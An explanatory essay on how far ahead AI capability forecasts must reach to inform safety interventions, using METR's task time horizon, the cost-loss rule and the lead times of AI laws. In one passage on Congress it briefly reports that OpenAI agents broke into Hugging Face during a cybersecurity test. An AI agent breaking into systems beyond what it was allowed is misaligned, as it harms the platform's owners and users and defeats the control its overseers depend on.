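# Matching AI forecast horizons to the lead times of safety interventions

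## What are lead times and forecast horizons?

The *lead time* of a measure for reducing AI risks is the time from the decision to start it until it has its intended effect. For a law, this includes the time a legislature needs to draft, negotiate and pass it, and the time an agency then needs to hire people who can enforce it. The *forecast horizon* is how far into the future a forecast reaches, counted from the day someone makes it. Anyone who wants to act on a forecast has to compare the two, because a correct prediction about next spring is of little use to a government whose only remedy is a law that would take longer than that to work. The problem became pressing in November 2026, when several forecasters moved their estimates for automated AI research to 2027 and a dispute began over whether new legislation could still take effect in time.

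Measures of this kind go by the name of *interventions*. Five of them differ enough in their timing to need separate treatment:

- Laws can oblige developers to test their models, report incidents or install safeguards, including developers who would not do so by choice.
- Data centre permits give an authority some control over computing power. Companies train and run the most capable models in very large data centres, so a refusal, a delay or a condition on a permit affects how fast AI development can grow and under what rules.
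- Export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to particular countries or buyers, in order to slow the development of dangerous systems there.
- Training and release decisions lie with the companies. A developer can postpone a training run until its security is good enough, or give a new model to a small group first, while mistakes are still cheap to fix.
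- Evaluation suites are collections of tests for particular abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A test makes no model safer by itself, but it can show when some other measure is due.

Companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The report also lists "if-then commitments" among current risk management practices. In such a commitment, a developer promises in advance to add a particular safeguard if its models reach a stated level of ability.

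### Lead time

Lead time can be split into deciding, carrying out and taking effect. Deciding starts with the first resolve to act and ends when the people in charge have chosen and approved a measure. Carrying out is the practical work that follows. Taking effect is the wait until the finished measure changes what it was meant to change.

Suppose a river will top its banks at six in the evening. The town council needs an hour to agree on a plan, and crews need four hours to fill and lay sandbags and another hour to patch the wall before it holds back water. The council must therefore start by noon. A warning at two o'clock, even if it is accurate to the minute, comes too late for sandbags but leaves plenty of time to move cars and elderly residents to higher ground. Whether a warning is late depends on what people want to do with it.

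For a law that requires developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, deciding covers the drafting, negotiations and votes. Carrying out the law means that a regulator recruits testers and writes the test procedure while companies prepare for the tests. The law takes effect when a developer holds back or repairs a model that it would otherwise have released. The lead time runs until then, not just until the vote, because passing the law does not by itself reduce the risk.

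Specialists seem to agree that the later stages deserve attention. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts about the future of AI rules over two rounds in 2024. The panel largely agreed that whether regulation stays useful as technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical wording. These are the opinions of a small panel with hardly any industry members, and they don't measure how long any stage takes.

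*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar division for robots and other machines that run on AI models. It separates the time it takes for a technology's effects to become reliably visible, the time institutions then need to begin a substantive response, and the time before support reaches the workers and regions that need it. Liu counts a new enforceable duty or a funded programme as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. The lead time defined above starts later, with a decision, so it excludes any months that pass before somebody notices the problem.

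### Forecast horizon

A forecast made on 1 December 2026 about the end of 2028 has a forecast horizon of 25 months. That horizon stays fixed, but the warning time shrinks as the end of 2028 approaches. An official who first reads the forecast on 1 December 2027 has 13 months left.

On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task the best AI model could handle by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the median guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. The forecast horizon, which is how far ahead Cotra was looking, was eleven and a half months. The 24 hours is a prediction of a different quantity, a measure of AI ability that also has "time horizon" in its name.

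### METR's task time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This measure is best called the *task time horizon*, to distinguish it from the forecast horizon.

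METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of them self-contained and with results that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and falls back on estimates. A model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

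$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human working time, $a$ reflects how able the model is, and $b$ reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% task time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, $\log t = a/b$. The curve crosses 80% at $\log t = (a - 1.39)/b$, so a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

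A task time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define a horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human timings come from people who were new to the task, and someone who knew the project well would probably be quicker.

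The measure became famous for its growth. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at around seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a shorter doubling time of four months. The difference in projected task length grows quickly with the forecast horizon. Over two years, task length grows about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 64-fold with a four-month one.

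In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human timings as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error is less serious for questions about dates, because at one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of progress. Whether five months matters depends on the intervention. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself, and that the available data cannot rule this out.

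Another problem with reading the trend as steady progress is that equal doublings of the time horizon need not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

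The larger dispute is over how well the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the 80% task time horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies, and found the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Still, the direction of the gap is unsurprising, because METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do markedly worse when people judge the whole result rather than only whether it passes an automatic check.

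METR has since broadened the test to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reported that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The trend is therefore decent evidence about when models will manage long, checkable software tasks, but decisions that depend on research judgment need a separate forecast of that ability.

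### Resolution criteria

Forecasters can score their predictions only if they agree beforehand on what counts as correct. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding how a forecasting question turned out. The question "Will an AI model reach a task time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026?" leaves a lot undefined, even though it sounds precise.

Cotra's January forecast does not state a success rate or say how to judge the outcome if the measurement is vague. Seven weeks after the forecast, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative, but the interval includes values both below and above 24 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which would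 have made a 24-hour result hard to defend. METR also does not test every model, and in March it corrected an error that had affected earlier measurements. A careful question writer would say which version of the test counts, whether the central estimate is enough, and what happens if METR never measures the leading model, because otherwise two forecasters who expect the same future can give different probabilities.

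### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a difficulty with acting early on a technology. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, customers and whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, by the time people understood what car traffic would do to cities, they had already built those cities around roads.

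Ojanen and colleagues see the Collingridge dilemma in AI, where a system's risks are hard to forecast until its developers have deployed it at scale, and hard to regulate afterwards. Collingridge did not think forecasting could provide the necessary knowledge while change was still easy, because people could not predict a technology's social consequences well enough. He advised them to keep the technology changeable, so that they could correct mistakes once they saw them. This is a serious objection to relying on forecasts, although it applies less to a narrow question about what models will be able to do in a year than to a broad one about how AI will affect society.

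Scholars of technology law describe a related difficulty, the *pacing problem*, which Liu sums up as a growing gap between rapid technological change and the slower adaptation of laws and institutions. This problem is about speed, whereas the Collingridge dilemma is about knowledge, so one can be solved without the other. A government with a perfect forecast of next year's models would know what to regulate, but it would still be late if it needed more than a year to put a law in place.

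Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems become noticeably more capable from one month to the next, whereas a major law usually takes years to get from first draft to working practice. They report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

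A duty to report serious incidents can remain useful however capable AI models become, even if laws change more slowly than the technology. Rules that depend on a technical fact become outdated more easily. Some governments decide which models need extra risk management based on how much computing power was used to train them, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers. A model could then stay below the threshold and still be as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

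## How early must a forecast arrive to change a decision?

A forecast can change when an intervention starts only if it arrives before the decision and covers the period in which the starting date matters. That period, the *decision window*, runs from the earliest date a measure started today could take effect to the date it would take effect if the decision maker waited until the next opportunity to start it.

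The town council with the sandbags needed six hours to protect its river wall. Suppose nobody knows when the river will flood, and the council meets at noon and again at two o'clock. If crews start at noon, the wall is ready at six, and if they start at two, it is ready at eight. Neither start would protect the wall from a flood before six, and either would protect it from a flood after eight, so starting at noon instead of two helps only if the river floods between six and eight.

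### Deriving the window

The general case involves three quantities, all counted from today. $L$ is the lead time of the intervention. $R$ is the review interval, the time until the decision maker can next make the same decision. $T$ is the unknown time until the danger arrives.

- If $T < L$, the danger arrives before the measure works, even if work starts today.
- If $L \le T \le L+R$, the measure protects only if work starts today.
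- If $T > L+R$, the decision maker can wait for the next review and still have protection in time.

Write $D$ for the loss that the measure would avert and $C$ for the extra cost of acting one review interval early. Acting now then pays, on average, if

$$P(L \le T \le L+R) \times D > C$$

$C$ is usually smaller than the full cost of the measure. If a legislature would pass the same law next year anyway, passing it now adds a year of compliance costs, plus the harm from any drafting mistakes that another year of evidence would have prevented.

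For a law with a lead time of 24 months and yearly reviews, a forecast has to reach 36 months ahead to cover the whole window, which runs from month 24 to month 36. A shorter forecast can still weaken the case for the law. If forecasters see an 88% chance that the danger arrives within 24 months, the chance that it first arrives during the window is at most 12%. To show that the danger has a high chance of arriving during the window, they have to forecast beyond 24 months.

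### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have compared costs and probabilities in this way for about a century. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting and the use/value* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) describes papers from 1919 and 1922 in which the Swedish scientist used the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk. J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier published a formal derivation in 1955, and later work on the value of forecasts usually cites it.

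Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain the rule with an event planned for Saturday. Cancelling it in advance costs $C$ whatever the weather does. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and $D$ in bad weather, so with a probability $p$ of bad weather the average cost is $pD$. The organiser should cancel if $pD$ is larger than $C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

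The fraction on the right is the *cost-loss ratio*. Meteorologists write the loss as $L$, but here $L$ stands for the lead time. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, protecting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10%.

The test for the decision window uses the same rule with a different probability. A legislature needs the probability that the danger arrives during a particular period, rather than the organiser's probability of rain on Saturday. A danger can be 95% likely to arrive within four years but have only a 5% chance of arriving in the window for a law.

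The loss in the formula includes only what the measure could avert. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), which surveyed American farms and businesses, put their weather losses at about $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warning could have averted only $5.3 billion. It estimated that better forecasts, and better use of them, could save $739 million, or 14% of the avertable losses. The savings are smaller than the avertable losses partly because people still have to pay for protection even with a perfect forecast.

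Two assumptions behind the rule are harder to defend for AI than for weather. The first is that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time. Weather services can check this against thousands of past forecasts, while AI forecasters have a much shorter record. The second is that the user cares about the average result over many decisions. This is more reasonable for an airport that decides about fog every day than for a country that may get only one chance to pass a law to prevent a catastrophe.

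Some weather users can't plan around average losses, because a run of bad luck would bankrupt them. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) sets out a more cautious strategy for them, which allows for error in the forecast probability and generally leads them to protect more often. For take-off and landing decisions based on forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, the ordinary rule led to expenses of 10.3% of avertable losses and the cautious strategy to 11.2%. Paying extra for caution seems reasonable when nobody could recover from the loss, but the Seattle figures don't show how much extra to pay, which is a judgment about risk.

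### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government has a forecast of when a dangerous AI ability will arrive, then receives a revised forecast with a much earlier date.

| Chance that the danger has arrived by month | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 15% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Revised forecast | 40% | 70% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

The probability in a window is the figure for its end minus the figure for its beginning. A law with a lead time of 24 months and yearly reviews has a window from month 24 to month 36. In the original forecast, the probability in that window is 75% − 60% = 15%.

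| Intervention | Lead time (months) | Review interval (months) | Window (months) | Original forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 24 | 12 | 24 to 36 | 15% | 5% |
| Laboratory delay | 0 | 6 | 0 to 6 | 15% | 40% |
| Secure data centre | 36 | 12 | 36 to 48 | 7% | 2% |

Assume a cost-loss ratio of 10% for all three interventions. The law passes the test under the original forecast but fails under the revised one, even though the danger has become more urgent, because the chance of the danger arriving before the law can work has risen from 60% to 88%. The case for delaying a training run has become much stronger. The data centre fails under both forecasts, but with a ratio of 5% it would have passed under the original one.

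News that a danger is expected sooner can strengthen the case for a law. If everyone had expected the danger in thirty years, they would have thought it very unlikely to arrive between month 24 and month 36. News that moved the expected date to within three years would have made arrival in that period seem much more likely. The same kind of news can therefore strengthen the case for a slow measure at one time and weaken it a year later.

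A law that fails this test may still be worth passing, because the test compares starting now with starting at the next review, and there may not be a next review. If a legislature has one chance to act before an election and expects no other, the law protects people in every case where the danger arrives after month 24. That is up to 40% of cases under the original forecast and up to 12% under the revised one. The legislature should compare these figures with the full cost of the law, since not acting would avoid that cost rather than delay it by a year.

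The government also risks postponing forever. If a year passes without the danger, it has to recalculate, because the early arrival dates are no longer possible. The revised forecast gives a 30% chance of getting through the first 12 months. A law started then would have its window from month 36 to month 48, which holds 2 of those 30 percentage points, or about 7%. That is slightly more than the 5% of a year earlier, but still too low.

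### What a forecast is worth

Economists define the *value of information* as the amount by which a piece of information improves a decision. They compare the average result of the best choice without the information to the average result when the decision maker sees it before choosing. Information that could not change the choice has no value in this sense. James Taylor, a consultant on decision modelling, makes the same point in the journal *Foresight* (2025) when he asks what good a forecast was if nothing changes because of it.

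Suppose the law in the example would prevent a loss of 100 and passing it a year early costs 10. Under the original forecast, the window probability is 15%, so waiting would lead to an average loss of 15 and the government passes the law early. A new forecast that lowers the probability to 12% would not change that decision, because the average loss from waiting would still be more than 10. If the new forecast lowers it to 5%, the government would wait and save 5 on average.

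For the laboratory delay, the revision from 15% to 40% is far larger, but it does not change the choice between delaying and going ahead, because the delay already passed the test at 15%. The revision might still affect how long the delay should be.

If the government knew whether the danger would fall in the window, it would pay the 10 only in the 15% of cases where this happens, or 1.5 on average. Even a perfect forecast about the window is therefore worth at most 8.5 to this decision. A forecast published the day after the vote is worth nothing until the next review.

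Taylor recommends working backwards from the decision. In Taylor's example, a company decides three working days before the end of each month how much stock to reorder. By that day, it needs a forecast of the following month's sales for each product and location. The decision also determines how accurate the forecast must be, because it only has to be good enough to show which order is better. For an AI law, the equivalent starting points would be the date of the vote, the lead time and the cost-loss ratio.

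### Harm that continues after the danger arrives

The derivation assumes that all the harm happens at $T$, so a late measure is useless. This may be right for an AI takeover, which could be irreversible, but it is wrong for AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks, because these would continue for years and a late law could still reduce them.

In the general case, the benefit of having a measure one review interval sooner is the harm that it prevents between $L$ and $L+R$, including harm from a danger that arrived long before. Take the invented forecasts again, but spread the loss of 100 evenly over the five years after arrival, and suppose that the law stops all harm once it works. If the danger arrives before month 24, a law that works a year sooner prevents a fifth of the loss. If it arrives during the window, the law prevents about a tenth on average. The expected benefit is

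$$0.60 \times 20 + 0.15 \times 10 = 13.5$$

under the original forecast and

$$0.88 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 10 = 18.1$$

under the revised one. The law now passes both times, and the earlier arrival has made the case for it stronger. Two people who agree on every date can thus draw opposite conclusions from the same revision, if one is thinking of a single irreversible event and the other of a harm that accumulates.

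Protection may also be partial. If a law prevents only half of the loss, a 15% window counts as 7.5% and fails at a ratio of 10%. But some measures can start small and improve. Jewson and colleagues mention a sea wall that a local government could build now and raise if the projections worsen, although this would probably cost more than building it once.

The derivation assumes that the arrival date $T$ does not depend on the decision, but some interventions change it. A laboratory delay, for example, may postpone the danger itself, and the extra months could allow a slower measure to take effect in time.

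### Alarm can shorten lead times

Lead times can also change. A forecast that puts the danger a year earlier could persuade a legislature to work faster. If alarm cut the law's lead time from 24 months to 12, the window would run from month 12 to month 24. Under the revised forecast, that window would contain 88% − 70% = 18% of the probability, enough for the law to pass the test again.

Alarm might also come later, which complicates this argument. Suppose a law takes 24 months if work starts now, but would take only 12 if work started next year, after a serious incident. Either way, the law would take effect in month 24, so starting now would gain no time. The window therefore runs from the lead time of a measure started today to the review interval plus the lead time of a measure started at the next review. Anyone who expects future alarm to shorten lead times has less reason to act now,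 but relying on this is risky because the event that causes the alarm may be the harm the law was meant to prevent.

When the lead time is uncertain, the window probability is an average over the possible lead times. If the law is equally likely to take 12 or 24 months wherever it starts, its window probability under the original forecast is the average of 25% and 15%, or 20%.

### Waiting brings information

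By the next review, people will know more. Jewson and colleagues add this to the cost-loss rule by giving the event organiser a second forecast. The organiser can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and perhaps have to cancel at a higher price. Cancelling on Thursday is right if

$$C_{\text{Thu}} < p' \, C_{\text{Fri}} + (1-p')\,\hat{p}\, D$$

Here $p'$ is the chance, as estimated on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel. $\hat{p}$ is the chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast is not bad enough to cancel. The right-hand side is the average cost of waiting. The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if waiting would add to the cost, because Friday's forecast will be better.

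The main drawback of delaying an AI law is the time spent without its protection, and the benefit is the chance of avoiding an unnecessary law. Suppose the law costs 20 in total whenever it starts, and next year's evidence has a 50% chance of persuading legislators to drop it. Waiting then saves 10 on average, which would explain the cost-loss ratio of 10% in the example. The saving is smaller if legislators might drop the law by mistake.

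The value of waiting a year therefore depends largely on how much people will learn in that time. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty about transformative AI will probably last until it arrives, when only the bluntest responses will be left. If next year's forecast is as vague as this year's, waiting will have done very little to improve the decision.

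Forecasts in other fields tend to improve as the date approaches. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (Catt, 2026) analysed almost 48,000 monthly series, including economic, financial and demographic ones. Depending on the type of series, a current value contained 51% to 61% less information about the value 18 months ahead than about the value one month ahead. This only weakly supports waiting in the case of AI, which has no long and regular record.

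*Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) gives a more general argument for short-range forecasts. It models someone who keeps adjusting to changing conditions, receives new forecasts every period, and faces costs that rise disproportionately with the size of each adjustment. When adjustment costs are low, accuracy about the near future is most valuable. When they are high and the person is patient, the most valuable forecast looks further ahead, but often only one or two periods.

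Millner and Heyen also applied the model to 45 years of Atlantic hurricane forecasts. Long-range forecasts had improved most, but for many users most of the added value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range.

Their result fits a laboratory that can pause or resume a training run at short notice. It transfers poorly to a law or a data centre, because adjustments in the model are expensive but take effect immediately. If hiring and training a regulator's staff takes a year, spending more in month 23 will not make the regulator ready by month 24. For slow measures, short-range accuracy cannot replace a forecast that reaches the window, though it can help with later choices, such as whether to finish or abandon a project.

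Decision makers could more easily choose between acting and waiting if forecasters also published how much their estimates are likely to change before the next review. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2022) recommends that weather services do this. A legislature can also make waiting less risky by reviewing the question more often, or by agreeing in advance on a trigger that starts the measure without a new debate.

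### False alarms

At a cost-loss ratio of 10%, a government should act even when there is a 90% chance that starting early will make no difference. In the worked example, the original forecast gives a 60% chance that the law comes too late, a 25% chance that it could have waited a year, and a 15% chance that starting now was necessary. In the first two cases, which together have an 85% chance, critics will be able to call the decision a mistake even if it was right given what people knew.

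The direct cost of a false alarm, such as a useful product reaching patients a year late, belongs in $C$. The loss of credibility is harder to include. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith applied the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy to study this loss. They estimated that an hour of six villagers' time was worth $60 and the sheep at risk $600, so the boy should have raised the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf reached 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms would then have been false, and the villagers stopped coming well before that.

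Roulston and Smith then assumed that people obey warnings less often when the warning threshold is lower. In their simplest version, the share who obey equals the threshold, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. The best threshold for a cheap precaution then rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. In versions with rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%, because those users hardly responded to any warnings. Roulston and Smith concede that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

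Companies have to obey an AI law even if they don't believe the forecast behind it, whereas people can ignore a siren. But legislators have to believe the forecast before they will pass the law, and they may be less willing to act on a second warning if the first looked wrong. Ord expects something like this in 2027, because many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year, though it was meant as an illustration. This is a good reason to state probabilities clearly and to prefer measures that would be useful even if the forecast is wrong, but a poor reason to wait for 58% certainty about a catastrophe.

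### Why a median date is not enough

Forecasters often summarise their views with a median, the date by which they think the danger is as likely as not to have arrived. A median does not show how much probability falls in a particular window. Two forecasters could both give a median of 24 months, while one sees a 55% chance of arrival by month 36 and the other 90%. The first would then see a 5% chance of arrival during the law's window, between months 24 and 36, and the second a 40% chance.

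A median can also make a measure look too late to help when it isn't. In the worked example, the original forecast has a median of about 19 months if the probability rises evenly between the dates in the table. An official who knew only this number might abandon a law that takes 24 months, even though the law passes the test.

Ord illustrates the problem with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, his median was 2030, but his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. By American presidential term, he put the probability at 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. For a measure that would take effect at the start of the next term, and would otherwise have to wait another four years, the window probability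 is therefore 35%, which can't be worked out from the median alone.

Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, but he would not rule out its arrival within nine months when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in August 2026. Someone planning a laboratory delay needs the probability for those nine months, and the median is almost irrelevant to them.

Forecasters can fix much of this without becoming more accurate. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, found that weather services could make their forecasts more valuable by changing only how they communicated them. For AI, a useful form would be a table of cumulative probabilities at intervals of six or twelve months, out to the longest lead time plus its review interval. Each decision maker could then take the two probabilities relevant to their own measure and subtract one from the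 other.

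## How far ahead must forecasts for AI laws look?

AI laws have taken from one to about seven years to go from first proposal to the date their main duties take effect. A six-month forecast is too short for deciding whether to propose one, though it may be long enough for an emergency law. Legislators also need forecasts to write the text, because its assumptions about future AI models have to hold until it can be amended.

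The first published proposal is the most practical starting point for measuring a law's lead time, because it has a date. Measuring from there slightly understates the lead time, because someone must first decide on the law and draft it, and companies may need time to change their behaviour after a duty begins.

### From proposal to duties

| Law | First proposal | Passed or signed | Duties begin | Months from proposal |
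|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 | 87 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | After November 2025 | By July 2026 | December 2026 | Under 13 |
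| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications, and most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Anyone who had planned around that deadline was off by at least 16 months, so a law's published start date is also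 a forecast that can be wrong.

The same amendment shows how quickly the EU can act on something narrow. It bans AI apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. Parliament and the member states added it after users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the New Year. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. Legislators could add it to a bill already in progress, and companies could comply without waiting for a technical standard.

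In California, the lead time depends on when you start counting. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, but added its main duties, on transparency and incident reporting, only in July, after the experts had reported. Those duties began on 1 January 2026, less than 6 months after they were added, 12 months after SB 53 was introduced and 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. The shortest figure understates the lead time for a legislature starting from nothing, because much of the preparation had already been done for SB 1047.

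New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has similar duties, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes and signed it in December 2025. Its duties apply from 1 January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced.

These figures mostly describe laws that passed, which makes legislating look quicker than it is. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days of enactment. As of June 2026, the Senate had not debated it on the floor, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A fair estimate of lead times would count such bills as unfinished rather than leave them out.

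A low chance of passing is a weaker reason not to start on a bill than it seems. In the cost-loss test, a one-in-three chance of passing cuts the bill's expected benefit to a third, but it also cuts the expected compliance cost to about a third. Legislators spend time and political effort whether or not the bill passes, and this matters most when they could have worked on another measure instead.

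### Laws passed after a shock

Congress can decide much faster when it is alarmed. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and President George W. Bush signed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days later, on 3 October. The first payments to banks followed on 28 October. The Treasury could act this quickly because it mainly had to spend money, which required no new inspectors or standards.

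After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took ten weeks to pass the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Bush signed on 19 November. The law gave a new federal agency one year to take over passenger screening at airports, and the agency met the deadline. The effort had very strong political support and a large budget, and the full system was in place 14 months after the attacks.

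The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is closer to an AI safety law, because it made companies check themselves and submit to outside audits. President Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, 35 days after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion. The House had passed one version in April, and a Senate committee had approved another a week before the admission. Even so, the first large companies did not have to report on their internal controls until financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, more than two years after the signing.

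In all three cases, alarm shortened the time taken to reach a decision more than the time taken to implement it. The earlier calculation, in which alarm cuts a law's lead time from 24 months to 12, therefore underestimates the lead time for a law that needs a new regulator and overestimates it for a simple ban.

The three are also a biased sample, because people remember the shocks after which Congress acted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pushed for a committee to work through another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker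 hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In early December, more than four months after the break-in, Congress still had not passed a law in response. Congress may act as fast as it did in 2001 or 2008 only after a larger shock, or one with victims.

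### How a law's own forecast ages

A law that covers only some AI models has to define which ones, and that definition amounts to a forecast of which models will be dangerous once the law applies. Most lawmakers have used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. President Joe Biden used a threshold of $10^{26}$ in an executive order of October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use the same threshold.

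The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold and no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the EU was still negotiating. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on a threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. GPT-4 was then one of very few models known or thought to exceed it. By June 2025, two months before the duties began, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

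In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than $10^{26}$. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. For a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

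Whether the growing number of covered models is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. If a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations is dangerous, it remains dangerous when a hundred others exist, and the law should cover them all. If lawmakers want to single out the few most advanced models because nobody yet understands their risks, a fixed threshold gradually stops doing that. A relative threshold goes out of date more slowly, but it makes a company's duties depend on how much its rivals spend.

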